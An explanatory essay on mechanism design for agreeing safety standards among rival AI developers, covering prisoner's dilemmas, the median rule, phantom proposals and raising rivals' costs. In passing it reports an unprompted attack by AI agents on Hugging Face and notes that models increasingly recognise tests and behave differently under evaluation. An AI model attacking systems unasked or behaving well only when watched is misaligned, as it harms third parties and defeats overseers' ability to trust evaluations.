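# Mechanism design for agreeing common safety standards among competing AI developers

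## Why rival AI developers might want one binding standard

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. They compete for customers, staff and investors, and each decides for itself how long to test a new model, what to spend on making it safe and when to release it. A common safety standard would replace some of those separate decisions with one requirement. But developers disagree about how strict the requirement should be, and each knows things about its own costs that its rivals cannot see. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for parties in that position. One simple example is the median rule, under which every developer proposes a level of strictness and the middle proposal binds them all.

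In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said that development should slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Any of these companies could slow down on its own, so their leaders' reasons for wanting a rule instead need explaining.

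### Two developers, two choices

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between being careful (doing a full programme of safety work before release) and being careless (skipping most of it). The numbers below are ratings, invented for illustration, of how good each outcome is for each developer, including everything it cares about, from profit to its own stake in avoiding a disaster.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
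|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A is careless** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by being careless, because it then ships sooner and takes B's customers. If B is careless, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being careless too. A therefore gets one more unit by being careless whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both are careless and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios used in its 2026 headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

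Promises don't solve this problem, because if A believes B's promise to be careful, A does best by breaking its own. A rule that binds both developers removes the two outcomes in which only one is careful, leaving a choice between 3 each if both are careful and 1 each if neither is. A company can therefore want a restriction on itself that it would never adopt alone.

Developers describe their position in much the same way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects their wording from company documents. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind writes that its framework will reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations offer similar protection. OpenAI goes further and considers other actors' behaviour in its own risk assessment, so a lax rival can lower OpenAI's standard too. These statements come from interested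 parties, and "we can't do it alone" is also a convenient excuse, but they fit the table.

The table is a simplification, and its most questionable number is the 4, the payoff for being careless against a careful rival. If one careless developer can cause a disaster that ruins both, the 4 might be a 2. Being careful is then the best reply to a careful rival (3 against 2), while being careless is still the best reply to a careless one (1 against 0). Whether both are careful or both are careless, neither gains by switching alone, so each developer needs confidence in the other more than fear of a penalty. Game theorists call this version a stag hunt.

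The strategic game between AI developers depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with two firms that each choose a development speed between zero and one at every moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* below one. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

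If both firms start at the threshold and race for ever, their profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. If they instead keep exactly to the threshold, profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β), but there is no risk of disaster. Joint restraint is better when the effective hazard, a single disaster rate that sums up the danger of racing, exceeds the growth given up, (1 − *g*)(α − β). In a hypothetical example where racing adds 10% a year to profits and safety advances at half the maximum speed, restraint is better when the hazard exceeds 5% a year.

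Fudenberg and Koh find that whether two competing firms show restraint without a binding rule depends on the hazard. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of play that neither firm could improve on by changing its own conduct. When it is high, restraint (called pacing in the paper) is the only equilibrium, and a binding rule adds little. In between, both are equilibria, so the firms can go on racing although restraint would serve both at least as well. A common standard would then help by moving them from racing to restraint. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so a society that counts other losses would want restraint sooner than they do.

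### From careful or careless to a level

Real standards vary in strictness. A standard's *level* here is its strictness expressed as one number, such as hours of testing. A developer's *peak* is the level it would most like to bind every developer, including itself. This peak can be far above the level it would adopt alone.

In an invented example, five developers each gain an amount *b* for every hour by which the industry's average testing time rises, and each pays *cL*²/2 for *L* hours of its own testing. If one level binds all five, the average equals *L*, and each developer's net gain, *bL* − *cL*²/2, is largest at *L* = *b*/*c*. If a developer chooses alone, an extra hour of its own testing raises the average by only a fifth of an hour, so its best choice drops to *b*/(5*c*). With *b*/*c* at 500 hours, a developer can consistently want a binding 500-hour standard for everyone while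 testing for only 100 hours without one.

Anthropic's recent conduct fits this pattern. At the end of November 2026 it adopted a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Citing Reuters, Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for a law that would cover everyone. Free-riding is only one possible explanation for the gap. Anthropic describes the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step. The mathematician Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, thinks the number nearly worthless, as he writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that within hours of Amodei's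 essay, OpenAI's leaders published a different proposal, for flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass humans. Rivals who agree that there should be limits can therefore still disagree about the number and what it should measure.

### What a mechanism is

A mechanism is a set of rules that determines who reports what and which outcome follows from each combination of reports. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, bidders report sums of money, and the rules determine the winner and the price. For a safety standard, developers could report the levels they propose, and the outcome could be one level for all of them. Mechanism design is nicknamed "reverse game theory" (*Institutional AI*, 2026) because ordinary game theory takes the rules as given and predicts behaviour, while mechanism design starts from a desired behaviour or outcome and looks for rules that produce it.

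The difficulty is private information, which one party knows and the others do not. Only OpenAI knows what a month's delay would cost it, or how capable its unreleased models are. If everyone could see every developer's costs, a mediator could calculate a sensible level for the standard. Instead, the mediator has to ask, and a developer that dislikes strict rules has a reason to exaggerate those costs. Economists often study this problem through *direct* mechanisms, in which each party reports its private information and the rules make truthful reporting an equilibrium. Any equilibrium outcome of a more complicated scheme can also be reached with a direct mechanism, so studying only direct mechanisms leaves out no possible outcomes.

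### What "binding" requires

A common commitment binds only if someone can measure the level, check whether each developer meets it, and penalise breaches. The payoff table gives a rough size for the penalty. A developer gains one unit from carelessness in either column, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed one unit. The less likely detection is, the larger the penalty must be. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the penalty must exceed four units, which is more than a developer earns in the best cell of the table.

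Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators continuing access to each company, much like an employee's, and calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh give a reason to inspect companies as well as their products. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, a longer lag before deployment lets it build a bigger lead before its rival can react, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

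The companies' leaders differ on penalties. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance, though *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) reports that he also wants companies to set standards voluntarily while legislation is under way. Altman welcomes a federal framework but has said publicly that OpenAI need not wait for a law, or for an antitrust exemption, before acting on safety. Altman's position makes most sense if developers are in a stag hunt, or if breaching a standard already puts them at a disadvantage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one such disadvantage in hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He still concedes that the commercial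 race to the bottom is "very real".

Much of the machinery for a binding standard does not exist yet. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management efforts remained voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report*. The Frontier Model Forum, the main industry body, has no statutory authority and no mandatory membership, according to an article in Lawfare. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on one developer's plan for regulation, concludes that measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions mostly have yet to be built.

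### Three candidates for the level

Hours of outside testing before release are easy to count, and more hours mean a stricter standard, other things equal. But the number of hours doesn't show who does the testing, what access they have or how well they do it. Counting hours also assumes that an hour of testing is equally informative for every model, while Bengio and colleagues report that newer models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. Five hundred hours with a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test may reveal less than fifty hours with one that hasn't.

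A standard could also be based on the share of compute (processing time on specialised chips) that a developer uses for safety, which would put large and small developers on the same scale. But someone must decide what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could raise its share by relabelling such work as safety. Checking the figure would also require access to internal records. The nearest published idea is in Felstead (2025), *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, which lists shared compute for safety work among the ways developers could cooperate, partly to help smaller ones, but does not set a minimum share.

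A minimum number of months between frontier releases is the easiest of the three to check, since release dates are public. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a version that starts with a delay of two weeks and adds, for example, two more after each qualifying release, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. The parties would have to agree on which models count as frontier releases, which according to the post probably means setting thresholds for capability or compute. The rule also would not restrict what a developer does between releases, including using unreleased models internally to build their successors, which is the danger that Anthropic's 14 days address.

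All three candidates measure effort or time. Measuring danger directly would be better but is much harder, as Anterola and colleagues found when they tried to convert companies' existing thresholds into a common unit, expected harm per year. For cyberattacks, they could produce an illustrative calculation based on assumed parameters. OpenAI's cyberattack threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect, so a model can cross OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's. For biological weapons, there was too little evidence to support any number. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI has since suggested another scale, the perplexity its models reach in pretraining, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

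### The median rule

Under the median rule, each developer proposes one number on an agreed scale, and the middle proposal becomes the level for everyone, including those who proposed less. If five developers propose 100, 200, 400, 600 and 1,500 hours of outside testing, all five must do 400. If the strictest developer had proposed 5,000 hours, the result would still be 400, whereas the average would have risen from 560 to 1,260. With an even number of developers, the rule needs a convention, such as taking the lower of the two middle proposals. The rule requires no cost estimates or payments.

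Setting the standard at the middle developer's proposal has three possible problems. Economists have proved that parties will propose honestly if their preferences meet certain conditions, but competition between developers may well break those conditions. The middle developer's preferred level could also be far too low to protect the public. Finally, developers may not join, since any of them could stay out and do only as much as it wanted, or nothing.

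### Kinds of evidence

No published paper or post appears to apply a median rule, or any other vote on how strict a standard should be, to AI developers. In the closest work, Fudenberg and Koh model the race, and Anterola and colleagues derive a common minimum from estimates of risk. Arguments for or against the rule therefore have to draw on work about other settings.

Research on common safety standards draws first on theorems about voting, which hold for any group that meets their assumptions but don't establish whether AI developers meet them. Models of races show the direction in which a change in risk or secrecy shifts behaviour, but the size of the shift depends on the inputs chosen. Laboratory experiments show what people do under rules that the experimenter controls. For instance, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos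 and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Their planned comparison found no difference between a maximum private risk of 60% and one of 90%. Exploratory analysis of 338 participants then found that people chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so. These were individuals playing a short game, in a very different situation from company boards with billions at stake. Tests on language models are even further removed from such decisions. *GT-HarmBench (2026)* added standard mechanisms to the descriptions of 1,535 two-player scenarios, and the share of jointly best choices rose by between 0.04 and 0.31, depending on the model.

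The remaining evidence comes from climate agreements and industrial standards. These cases involve real parties, stakes, lobbying and defections. But each outcome had many causes, and none of the industries sold a product that could help build its own successor.

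## When a median rule makes honest proposals the best choice

The theorems about the median rule assume that developers have *single-peaked* preferences. This means that each developer has one most preferred level, its peak, and likes other levels less the further they lie from it on either side. On a scale from 0 to 10, a developer with a peak of 4 prefers 5 to 6 and 3 to 2. Levels on opposite sides of the peak can be ranked either way, so one developer with a peak of 4 may prefer 2 to 6 while another prefers 6 to 2. Single-peaked preferences are plausible for a safety standard. In the earlier example of testing hours, a developer's net gain from a common level, *bL* − *cL*²/2, rises up to its peak and falls after that.

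A rule is *strategy-proof* if no party can ever do better by proposing something other than its peak, whatever the others propose. Under Weymark's (2011) definition in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, a rule fails if even one party could gain from one lie in one situation. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) point out in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* that honesty is a party's best strategy under a strategy-proof rule, even when its beliefs about the others are wrong. OpenAI would therefore not need to predict Google DeepMind's proposal before making its own, and a mediator could treat each proposal as evidence of what that developer wants.

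### Five developers on a scale from 0 to 10

Five hypothetical developers have peaks of 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10. If they all propose their peaks, the median rule sets the level at 4.

The peak-7 developer would like a higher level, but if it proposed 10, three of the five proposals would still be 4 or lower, so the median would stay at 4. If it proposed 2, the proposals would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the level would fall to 3, which is further from its peak. The peak-1 developer would like a lower level, but proposing 0 would leave the level at 4, and proposing 6 would raise it to 6. The peak-4 developer already has its favourite level.

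The same argument works for any five proposals. If four are fixed and listed in order, the remaining developer can only move the standard within the interval from the second to the third. A proposal inside that interval becomes the standard, and a proposal outside it makes the nearer end the standard. Within the interval, a developer with single-peaked preferences likes its peak best if the peak lies there, and otherwise likes the end nearer its peak. Proposing its peak therefore always gets it the best level available. This holds whether the other four proposals are honest or dishonest, so the developer doesn't need to trust the others.

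| Developer's peak | The other four proposals | Levels it can bring about | Level if it is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 7, 10 | 4 to 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 7, 10 | 4 to 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 7, 10 | 3 to 7 | 4 |
| 7 | 1, 3, 4, 10 | 3 to 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 3 to 4 | 4 |

The median rule makes honest proposals the best choice, but it does not account for how strongly a developer feels. A developer that expects a catastrophe at any level below 9 has no more influence than one with a mild preference for 5.

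### What happens if the five average instead

The average of the five peaks is 5. Averaging looks fairer than taking the median because every proposal moves the result, but for the same reason a developer can gain by misstating its peak. If the other four are honest, the developer whose peak is 4 can propose 0 and bring the average down to 4.2, much closer to what it wants.

The others have the same opportunity. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, show that when every voter knows the others' preferences, there is only one equilibrium outcome, and nearly all voters propose one end of the scale or the other. In the example, the developers with peaks of 1, 3 and 4 propose 0, and those with peaks of 7 and 10 propose 10, which gives an average of 4.

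This equals the median only by coincidence. If the middle developer's peak were 3, the median rule would give 3, but averaging would still give 4, because two developers would propose 10 and the other three would propose 0, the lowest number allowed. The average also depends on where the scale ends. If it ran to 20, the peak-10 developer would propose 20, the peak-7 developer would propose 15, the rest would propose 0, and the level would be 7. Hours of testing have no natural maximum, so developers using an average would first have to argue about the largest number anyone may propose. Under the median rule, extending the scale would not change the result.

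Averaging protects minorities better than the median rule. If three developers want 0 and two want 10, the median rule gives 0 and averaging gives 4. In a later paper, Renault and Trannoy quantify the difference. If voters' average peak lies halfway along the scale, averaging with strategic voters gives a result within roughly a fifth of the scale's length of that point in the limiting case they analyse, while a weighted median could lie anywhere on the scale. A minority that wants strict safety rules therefore has a reason to dislike the plain median, though changing to an average isn't the only remedy.

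### From Black to Moulin

The economist Duncan Black studied majority votes between pairs of options in 1948. Among the five developers, level 4 beats level 5 by three votes to two, because the developers with peaks of 1, 3 and 4 all prefer it. It beats level 3 by the same margin, with votes from the developers with peaks of 4, 7 and 10. Weymark credits Black with showing that, when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, pairwise majority voting selects the median peak and is strategy-proof. The median rule therefore selects in one round the level that would win every pairwise vote.

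Restricting preferences is essential. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if parties may rank the options in any order, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which one party's favourite always wins. The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes, a condition that *Anti-exchange and coalitional strategy-proofness* (Vannucci, 2019) states explicitly. With two options, a party in a majority vote can only vote for or against the one it prefers, so it gains nothing by lying.

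Suppose three developers, A, B and C, must choose between a low, a medium and a high level. A ranks them low, medium, high. B ranks them medium, high, low. C ranks them high, low, medium. Each level loses a majority vote to another, because A and C prefer low to medium, A and B prefer medium to high, and B and C prefer high to low. Now consider any rule under which a level wins if two developers rank it first. If the rule picks low when all three are honest, B can avoid its worst outcome by falsely ranking high first, since C also ranks high first. If the rule picks medium, C can avoid its worst outcome by falsely ranking low first, and if it picks high, A can do so by falsely ranking medium first. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's proof covers all the other rules.

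The problem arises because C prefers either a strict standard or a lax one to anything in between. Single-peaked preferences exclude that ranking, but competition may well lead real developers to rank standards this way.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules for parties that have single-peaked preferences and submit only their peaks. He proved that if such a rule is strategy-proof, anonymous (it treats all parties alike) and efficient (no other level would suit some party better and none worse), it is a version of the median rule. Each version adds some fixed ballots, which later economists named phantoms, to the real ones and takes the median of the whole set.

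### Phantom proposals

A phantom proposal is a number that the parties write into the rules before anyone makes a proposal. The rules include one fewer phantom than there are developers, so five developers have four phantoms, and the rule picks the middle of the nine numbers. This is the highest level that at least five of the nine numbers meet or exceed. Phantoms at or above a level count toward those five, and developers' proposals must supply the rest.

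| Four phantoms | Level chosen when peaks are 1, 3, 4, 7, 10 | Developers who must propose a level, or a higher one, for it to be reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 4 | three |
| 0, 0, 8, 8 | 4 | three up to level 8, all five above it |
| 0, 8, 8, 8 | 7 | two up to level 8, all five above it |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | one up to level 8, all five above it |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | all five |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | one up to level 2, two up to 4, three up to 6, four up to 8, all five above it |

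Two phantoms at each end of the scale cancel out, leaving the plain median rule. Four phantoms at 8 make 8 the default, which changes only if all developers want to move it in the same direction. In the example, the developer whose peak is 10 alone prevents a reduction. Four phantoms at 0 produce the minimum rule, under which the lowest proposal becomes the standard for everyone.

Phantoms at 2, 4, 6 and 8 give the same outcome as averaging does when developers propose strategically. Renault and Trannoy show that, for five equal voters on this scale, the equilibrium under averaging is the median of the voters' peaks and these four numbers. Jennings and colleagues link evenly spaced phantoms to proportionality, meaning that if developers propose only 0 or 10, the level matches the share of them proposing 10. A group that likes the compromise averaging produces can therefore get it with honest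 proposals instead of exaggerated ones.

A phantom can stand for people whom no developer represents. The founders of an agreement might give the public two seats fixed at 8 and accept two seats fixed at 0 in return. The two pairs leave the level at 4. Replacing one phantom at 0 with another at 8 would raise the level to 7. A regulator could also hold such a seat, provided that it commits to its number in advance. If it chose the number after reading the proposals, or revised it each year based on last year's, developers would have a reason to shade their proposals to influence it. Developers who can guess one another's peaks will also argue over where to put the phantoms, and no theorem guarantees that they will be honest when they do.

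Moulin's efficiency condition is also questionable in this setting, because it counts only the interests of the parties that vote. If all five developers proposed 1, every choice of four phantoms would give a level of 1, however dangerous that was for everyone else. Weymark explains that without the condition, the rule uses one more phantom than there are parties, so five developers would have six. The level then stays within the range from the lowest phantom to the highest. Three phantoms at 3 and three at 10 give the median rule with a floor of 3. Peaks of 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10 still give 4, but five proposals of 1 give 3. Six phantoms at 8 amount to an ordinary regulation that sets the level at 8, and the rule is strategy-proof only because the developers' proposals have no effect.

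Jennings and colleagues also describe strategy-proof rules that are not anonymous and give some voters more weight, for instance because they represent more people or have judged better in the past. Developers could in principle be weighted by their share of frontier computing power, though that would give the most influence to the companies with the most to lose from a strict standard.

### What groups of developers can do

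With three developers, any two that make the same proposal set the level, because the median is then their number whatever the third proposes. With five developers, it takes three. The median rule is a form of majority rule, so a majority that agrees can set the level even though the rule is strategy-proof.

However, a coalition cannot lie in a way that leaves all its members better off. The developers with peaks of 7 and 10 both want a level above 4, but they already propose more than 4, so proposing even more changes nothing. To raise the level, they need one of the other three developers to help. That would move the level away from the peak-4 developer's favourite, and even further from the peaks of 1 and 3. The developers with peaks of 1 and 10 cannot both gain by lying together either, since any change that helps one hurts the other. Jennings and colleagues prove the same result for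 every strategy-proof rule of this kind. If all the members want to move the level in the same direction, their lies either leave it where it is or push it the wrong way. If they want to move it in different directions, any change hurts at least one of them.

The proof assumes that members have nothing to offer each other except their votes. Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, studied cases where one party can pay another to misreport. Suppose that each step towards its peak is worth $100 million to the peak-10 developer, and that each step away from its peak costs the peak-4 developer $50 million. If the peak-4 developer proposes 7, the level rises to 7, which is worth $300 million to the peak-10 developer and costs the peak-4 developer $150 million. Any payment between those sums leaves both better off. Schummer proved that, under fairly general conditions on what parties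 may value, only constant rules, whose result never depends on anyone's report, leave no room for such deals. Mizukami (2003) reached the same conclusion from weaker assumptions.

A better voting formula therefore won't remove the problem, so the parties would have to prohibit such payments and find ways to detect them. This may be hard among companies that do business with one another, because cheap computing power or a generous licence can serve as a bribe. A mechanism can also include payments openly, which raises different questions about costs and compensation.

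A developer can also get around the theorem by controlling who gets a seat. If two more companies joined the five and both proposed 0, the median would fall from 4 to 3, even if every proposal were honest. A developer with subsidiaries or close allies would therefore want a seat for each of them.

### What the theorem does and doesn't establish

Moulin's theorem applies to AI developers only if they meet its assumptions. One is that a developer cares only about the level that results. But a company might announce a proposal of 10 to look responsible, knowing that the level will stay at 4, and another might announce a low number to please its investors. Secret proposals would weaken both motives. A developer must also know its own peak, which is harder if that peak depends on what its rivals know about the dangers.

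An honest proposal is never worse for a developer than a dishonest one, but it is often no better. The peak-10 developer gets a level of 4 from every proposal of 4 or more. Núñez and Xefteris (2017), in *Implementation via approval mechanisms*, point out that if every party proposes the same level, whatever it is, nobody can change the result alone, so this is an equilibrium. Suppose all five developers habitually propose 2. Four of them want a higher level, but none can raise it by changing only its own proposal, so none has a strict reason to try. They could return to honest proposals without risk, and the level would rise if enough of them did. The theorem identifies a safe choice for each developer, but some of the experiments that Núñez and Xefteris cite found that people don't always make such choices.

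They propose an alternative in which each party submits a range of levels that it approves of, and the mechanism picks a level from the resulting distribution of support. In their version for the median, the median peak is the only equilibrium outcome, so the parties can't get stuck in a bad equilibrium. But this mechanism is harder to use than the median rule. A party whose peak is below the final level does best by approving everything from 0 up to that level, so it must work out where the others will end up, which it doesn't need to do under the median rule.

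### When some levels are not available

Real standards can have gaps. Suppose outside testers offer a short programme covering levels up to 4 and a full one covering levels 8 and above, with nothing in between. An obvious response is to round the median to the nearest available level, so that 5 becomes 4 and 7 becomes 8.

Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, prove that rules with jumps of this kind can be strategy-proof, but only under the stronger assumption that preferences are symmetric. A developer with symmetric preferences judges levels only by their distance from its peak, whether they are stricter or laxer. The formula *bL* − *cL*²/2 has this property, but many real preferences won't. If the middle developer has a peak of 5 but fears a lax standard more than a strict one, it may prefer 8 to 4. In that case, an honest proposal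 of 5 gets it 4, so it will propose 7 and get 8.

The better procedure is to list the available levels first and let each developer name its favourite among them. The developer with a peak of 5 then names 8. Weymark shows that Moulin's theorems hold on any set of two or more levels, with or without gaps, as long as preferences over those levels are single-peaked.

### Standards with more than one part

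A standard could set both the hours of outside testing and the months between frontier releases. Moulin described the two-dimensional case in 1980 as difficult but worth pursuing, and other economists have since settled much of it. The simplest method is to apply the median rule to each part separately. *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1999) sets out what this method requires of preferences. A developer must have single-peaked preferences over each part when the other parts are held fixed, and its favourite level on one part must not depend on the levels set for the others. Economists call this second requirement separability.

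Separability is doubtful for safety measures because some can replace others. A developer might want 500 hours of outside testing if releases can follow one another immediately, but only 200 hours if they must be six months apart, since the gap gives its own staff time to test. Its best proposal on hours then depends on the result of the vote on the gap, so it must again guess what its rivals will do.

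Even with separable preferences, voting on each part separately can leave everyone worse off than they need to be. *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness* (Peleg and Sudhölter, 1999) gives an example with three voters and three yes-or-no items. For AI developers, the items might be outside testing, security audits and published incident reports. Each developer favours one, perhaps because it already does it, and dislikes the other two. It gains 4 if its favoured item passes, and loses 1 and 2 if the others pass.

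If all three vote honestly, every item fails by two votes to one, and each developer gets 0. If all three items passed, each would get 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. The developers could agree to vote yes on everything, and none could gain by breaking the agreement alone, because each item would still pass by two votes to one. But if the first and second developers both voted against the third item, each of them would get 3 instead of 1, and the third would get −3. Peleg and Sudhölter prove that honest voting is always coalition-proof, which means that whenever everyone could gain from a joint lie, some smaller group would have a reason to break the agreement. This protects honest voting from joint lies even when, as in this example, the lie would help all three.

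Developers could avoid the problem by voting on complete packages, each specifying the hours, the audits and everything else, ordered from most lenient to strictest. The choice is then one-dimensional again, and the median rule works if each developer has single-peaked preferences over the packages. But whoever writes the packages gains a lot of influence, because a combination that isn't on the list can't win.

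## How competition changes what developers propose

Developers that vote on a standard also compete with one another, so each will judge a proposed standard partly by its effect on rivals. If a strict standard would burden a developer's rivals more than the developer, it will honestly propose a stricter one than it otherwise would. Competition can also make a developer prefer two distant levels of strictness to any level between them. An honest proposal may then not be its best strategy under the median rule, because the proof that the rule is strategy-proof assumes single-peaked preferences.

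### When rivals pay more for the same standard

An extension of the invented testing-hours example brings in rivalry. A common level *s* again gives each developer *bs* − *cs*²/2, so its peak is *b*/*c*, but *c* now differs between developers. Suppose that each developer also gains *k* times the amount by which its rivals' average cost exceeds its own, or loses *k* times the difference if its own cost is higher. If *r* is the rivals' average *c*, the payoff is

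*bs* − *cs*²/2 + *k*(*r* − *c*)*s*²/2,

and the peak is *b*/(*c* + *k*(*c* − *r*)). A developer with lower costs than its rivals has a smaller denominator than before, so its peak rises. A developer with higher costs wants a laxer standard than before.

The table shows two groups of three developers on a scale from 0 to 10, with *b* = 6.

| Costs (*c*) | Peaks without rivalry | Median | Peaks with *k* = 0.5 | Median |
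|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | 6, 3, 1 | 3 | 10, 4.8, 0.7 | 4.8 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 6, 1.2, 1 | 1.2 | 10, 1.04, 0.8 | 1.04 |

With rivalry, the developer with the lowest costs wants the highest standard on the scale in both groups. Its denominator is negative, meaning it gains more from the harm each increase does to its rivals than the increase costs it, so its payoff rises all the way up the scale.

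The same developer is in the middle with or without rivalry, so the result depends on how its cost compares with its rivals' costs. Its rivals' average cost is 3.5 in both groups. In the first group its own cost is 2, so it gains from strictness and the level rises. In the second its own cost is 5, so the level falls. More generally, rivalry raises the level when one or two developers have unusually high costs, and lowers it when one or two have unusually low costs.

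The three developers' joint payoff is highest at *b* divided by the average cost, because one developer's competitive gain is another's loss and these terms cancel out. That level is 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. The median rule gives a different level in each group even without rivalry, and rivalry widens both gaps. But the joint payoff leaves out everyone outside the industry, who may much prefer a level of 4.8 to 2.

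All these preferences are single-peaked, so no developer gains by misstating its peak. But the proposals are harder to interpret. In the first group, the middle developer proposes 4.8, though it would want only 3 if it ignored its rivals. A mediator who sees the 4.8 can't tell how much of it comes from concern about safety.

The size of *k* matters a great deal, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a rough idea of it. The paper studies companies that build competing products on one AI provider's model. A company's profit falls with its own costs and rises with its competitors' costs, more steeply when the products are closer substitutes. For small cost differences, the paper's profit formula matches the model above if *k* = γ(*m* − 1)/(2 − γ), where *m* is the number of companies and γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With three companies,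 *k* = 0.5 corresponds to γ = 0.4, so the example doesn't need unusually fierce competition.

However, Tsoy's costs are per unit sold, and competitors pass them on to customers through higher prices. Pre-release testing costs the same however many customers the model attracts, so it need not change a rival's prices. It hurts a rival mainly by delaying its product or by making a small company give up. For a standard based on testing hours, *k* could therefore be much smaller than the formula suggests, unless delay is very expensive.

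### Evidence from other industries

Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors leave. Raising rivals' costs requires no such loss and can be profitable even if the rivals stay, because their higher costs lead them to produce less, which raises prices. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing its sponsor almost nothing. Another is an industry-wide wage agreement in coal mining, which, according to one economist, raised costs more for small, labour-intensive mines than for large, mechanised ones. A safety standard that requires a fixed number of testing hours could have the same effect on a developer with few staff.

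Raising rivals' costs is profitable for a company when it raises the price the company can charge for its existing output by more than it raises the company's own average cost. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) shows, in a more general version of the model, that this is more likely if rivals' costs respond strongly to the strategy, the company's own costs respond little and customers have few alternatives.

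Salop and Scheffman also show that a measure that raises every firm's costs equally can increase profits across an industry. This can happen if newcomers can't easily enter, customers have few alternatives, and the cost of producing one more unit rises by more than the average cost. Prices then rise by more than the average cost does. So if all the leading AI developers supported a strict standard, that would not prove they were sacrificing profit.

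*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) collects cases in which companies seem to have acted this way. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter energy rules. Chrysler favoured a higher fuel-economy standard in the 1980s, after dropping many of its large cars, while General Motors and Ford generally opposed it. DuPont, a leader in substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, planned to stop making the old chemicals ahead of schedule. Some analysts thought it hoped to speed up regulation that would hurt its rivals.

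These cases show which companies supported strict rules, but the evidence about their motives is weaker. The account of Whirlpool's strategy comes from an executive at Maytag, a competitor. A company that has already paid for cleaner technology can also support a rule because complying now costs it little, without wanting to harm its competitors. Either motive raises the company's peak (the standard it most prefers), so the median rule would treat both motives the same way.

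### When the safest developer wants a weaker standard

The relative-cost model assumes that customers don't care how safe a product is. If they pay extra for safety, a developer with a good reputation for safety may lose from a standard it already meets, because the standard makes its rivals' products more like its own.

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, studied companies that choose a quality and then compete on price. A minimum standard forces the low-quality sellers to improve. The high-quality sellers already comply, but they improve too, to remain distinct and avoid a price war. They can't fully restore the quality gap, so price competition intensifies, and customers get better products and pay less for a given quality. Ronnen concludes that such standards are especially useful when good products also benefit third parties, as safety products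 do.

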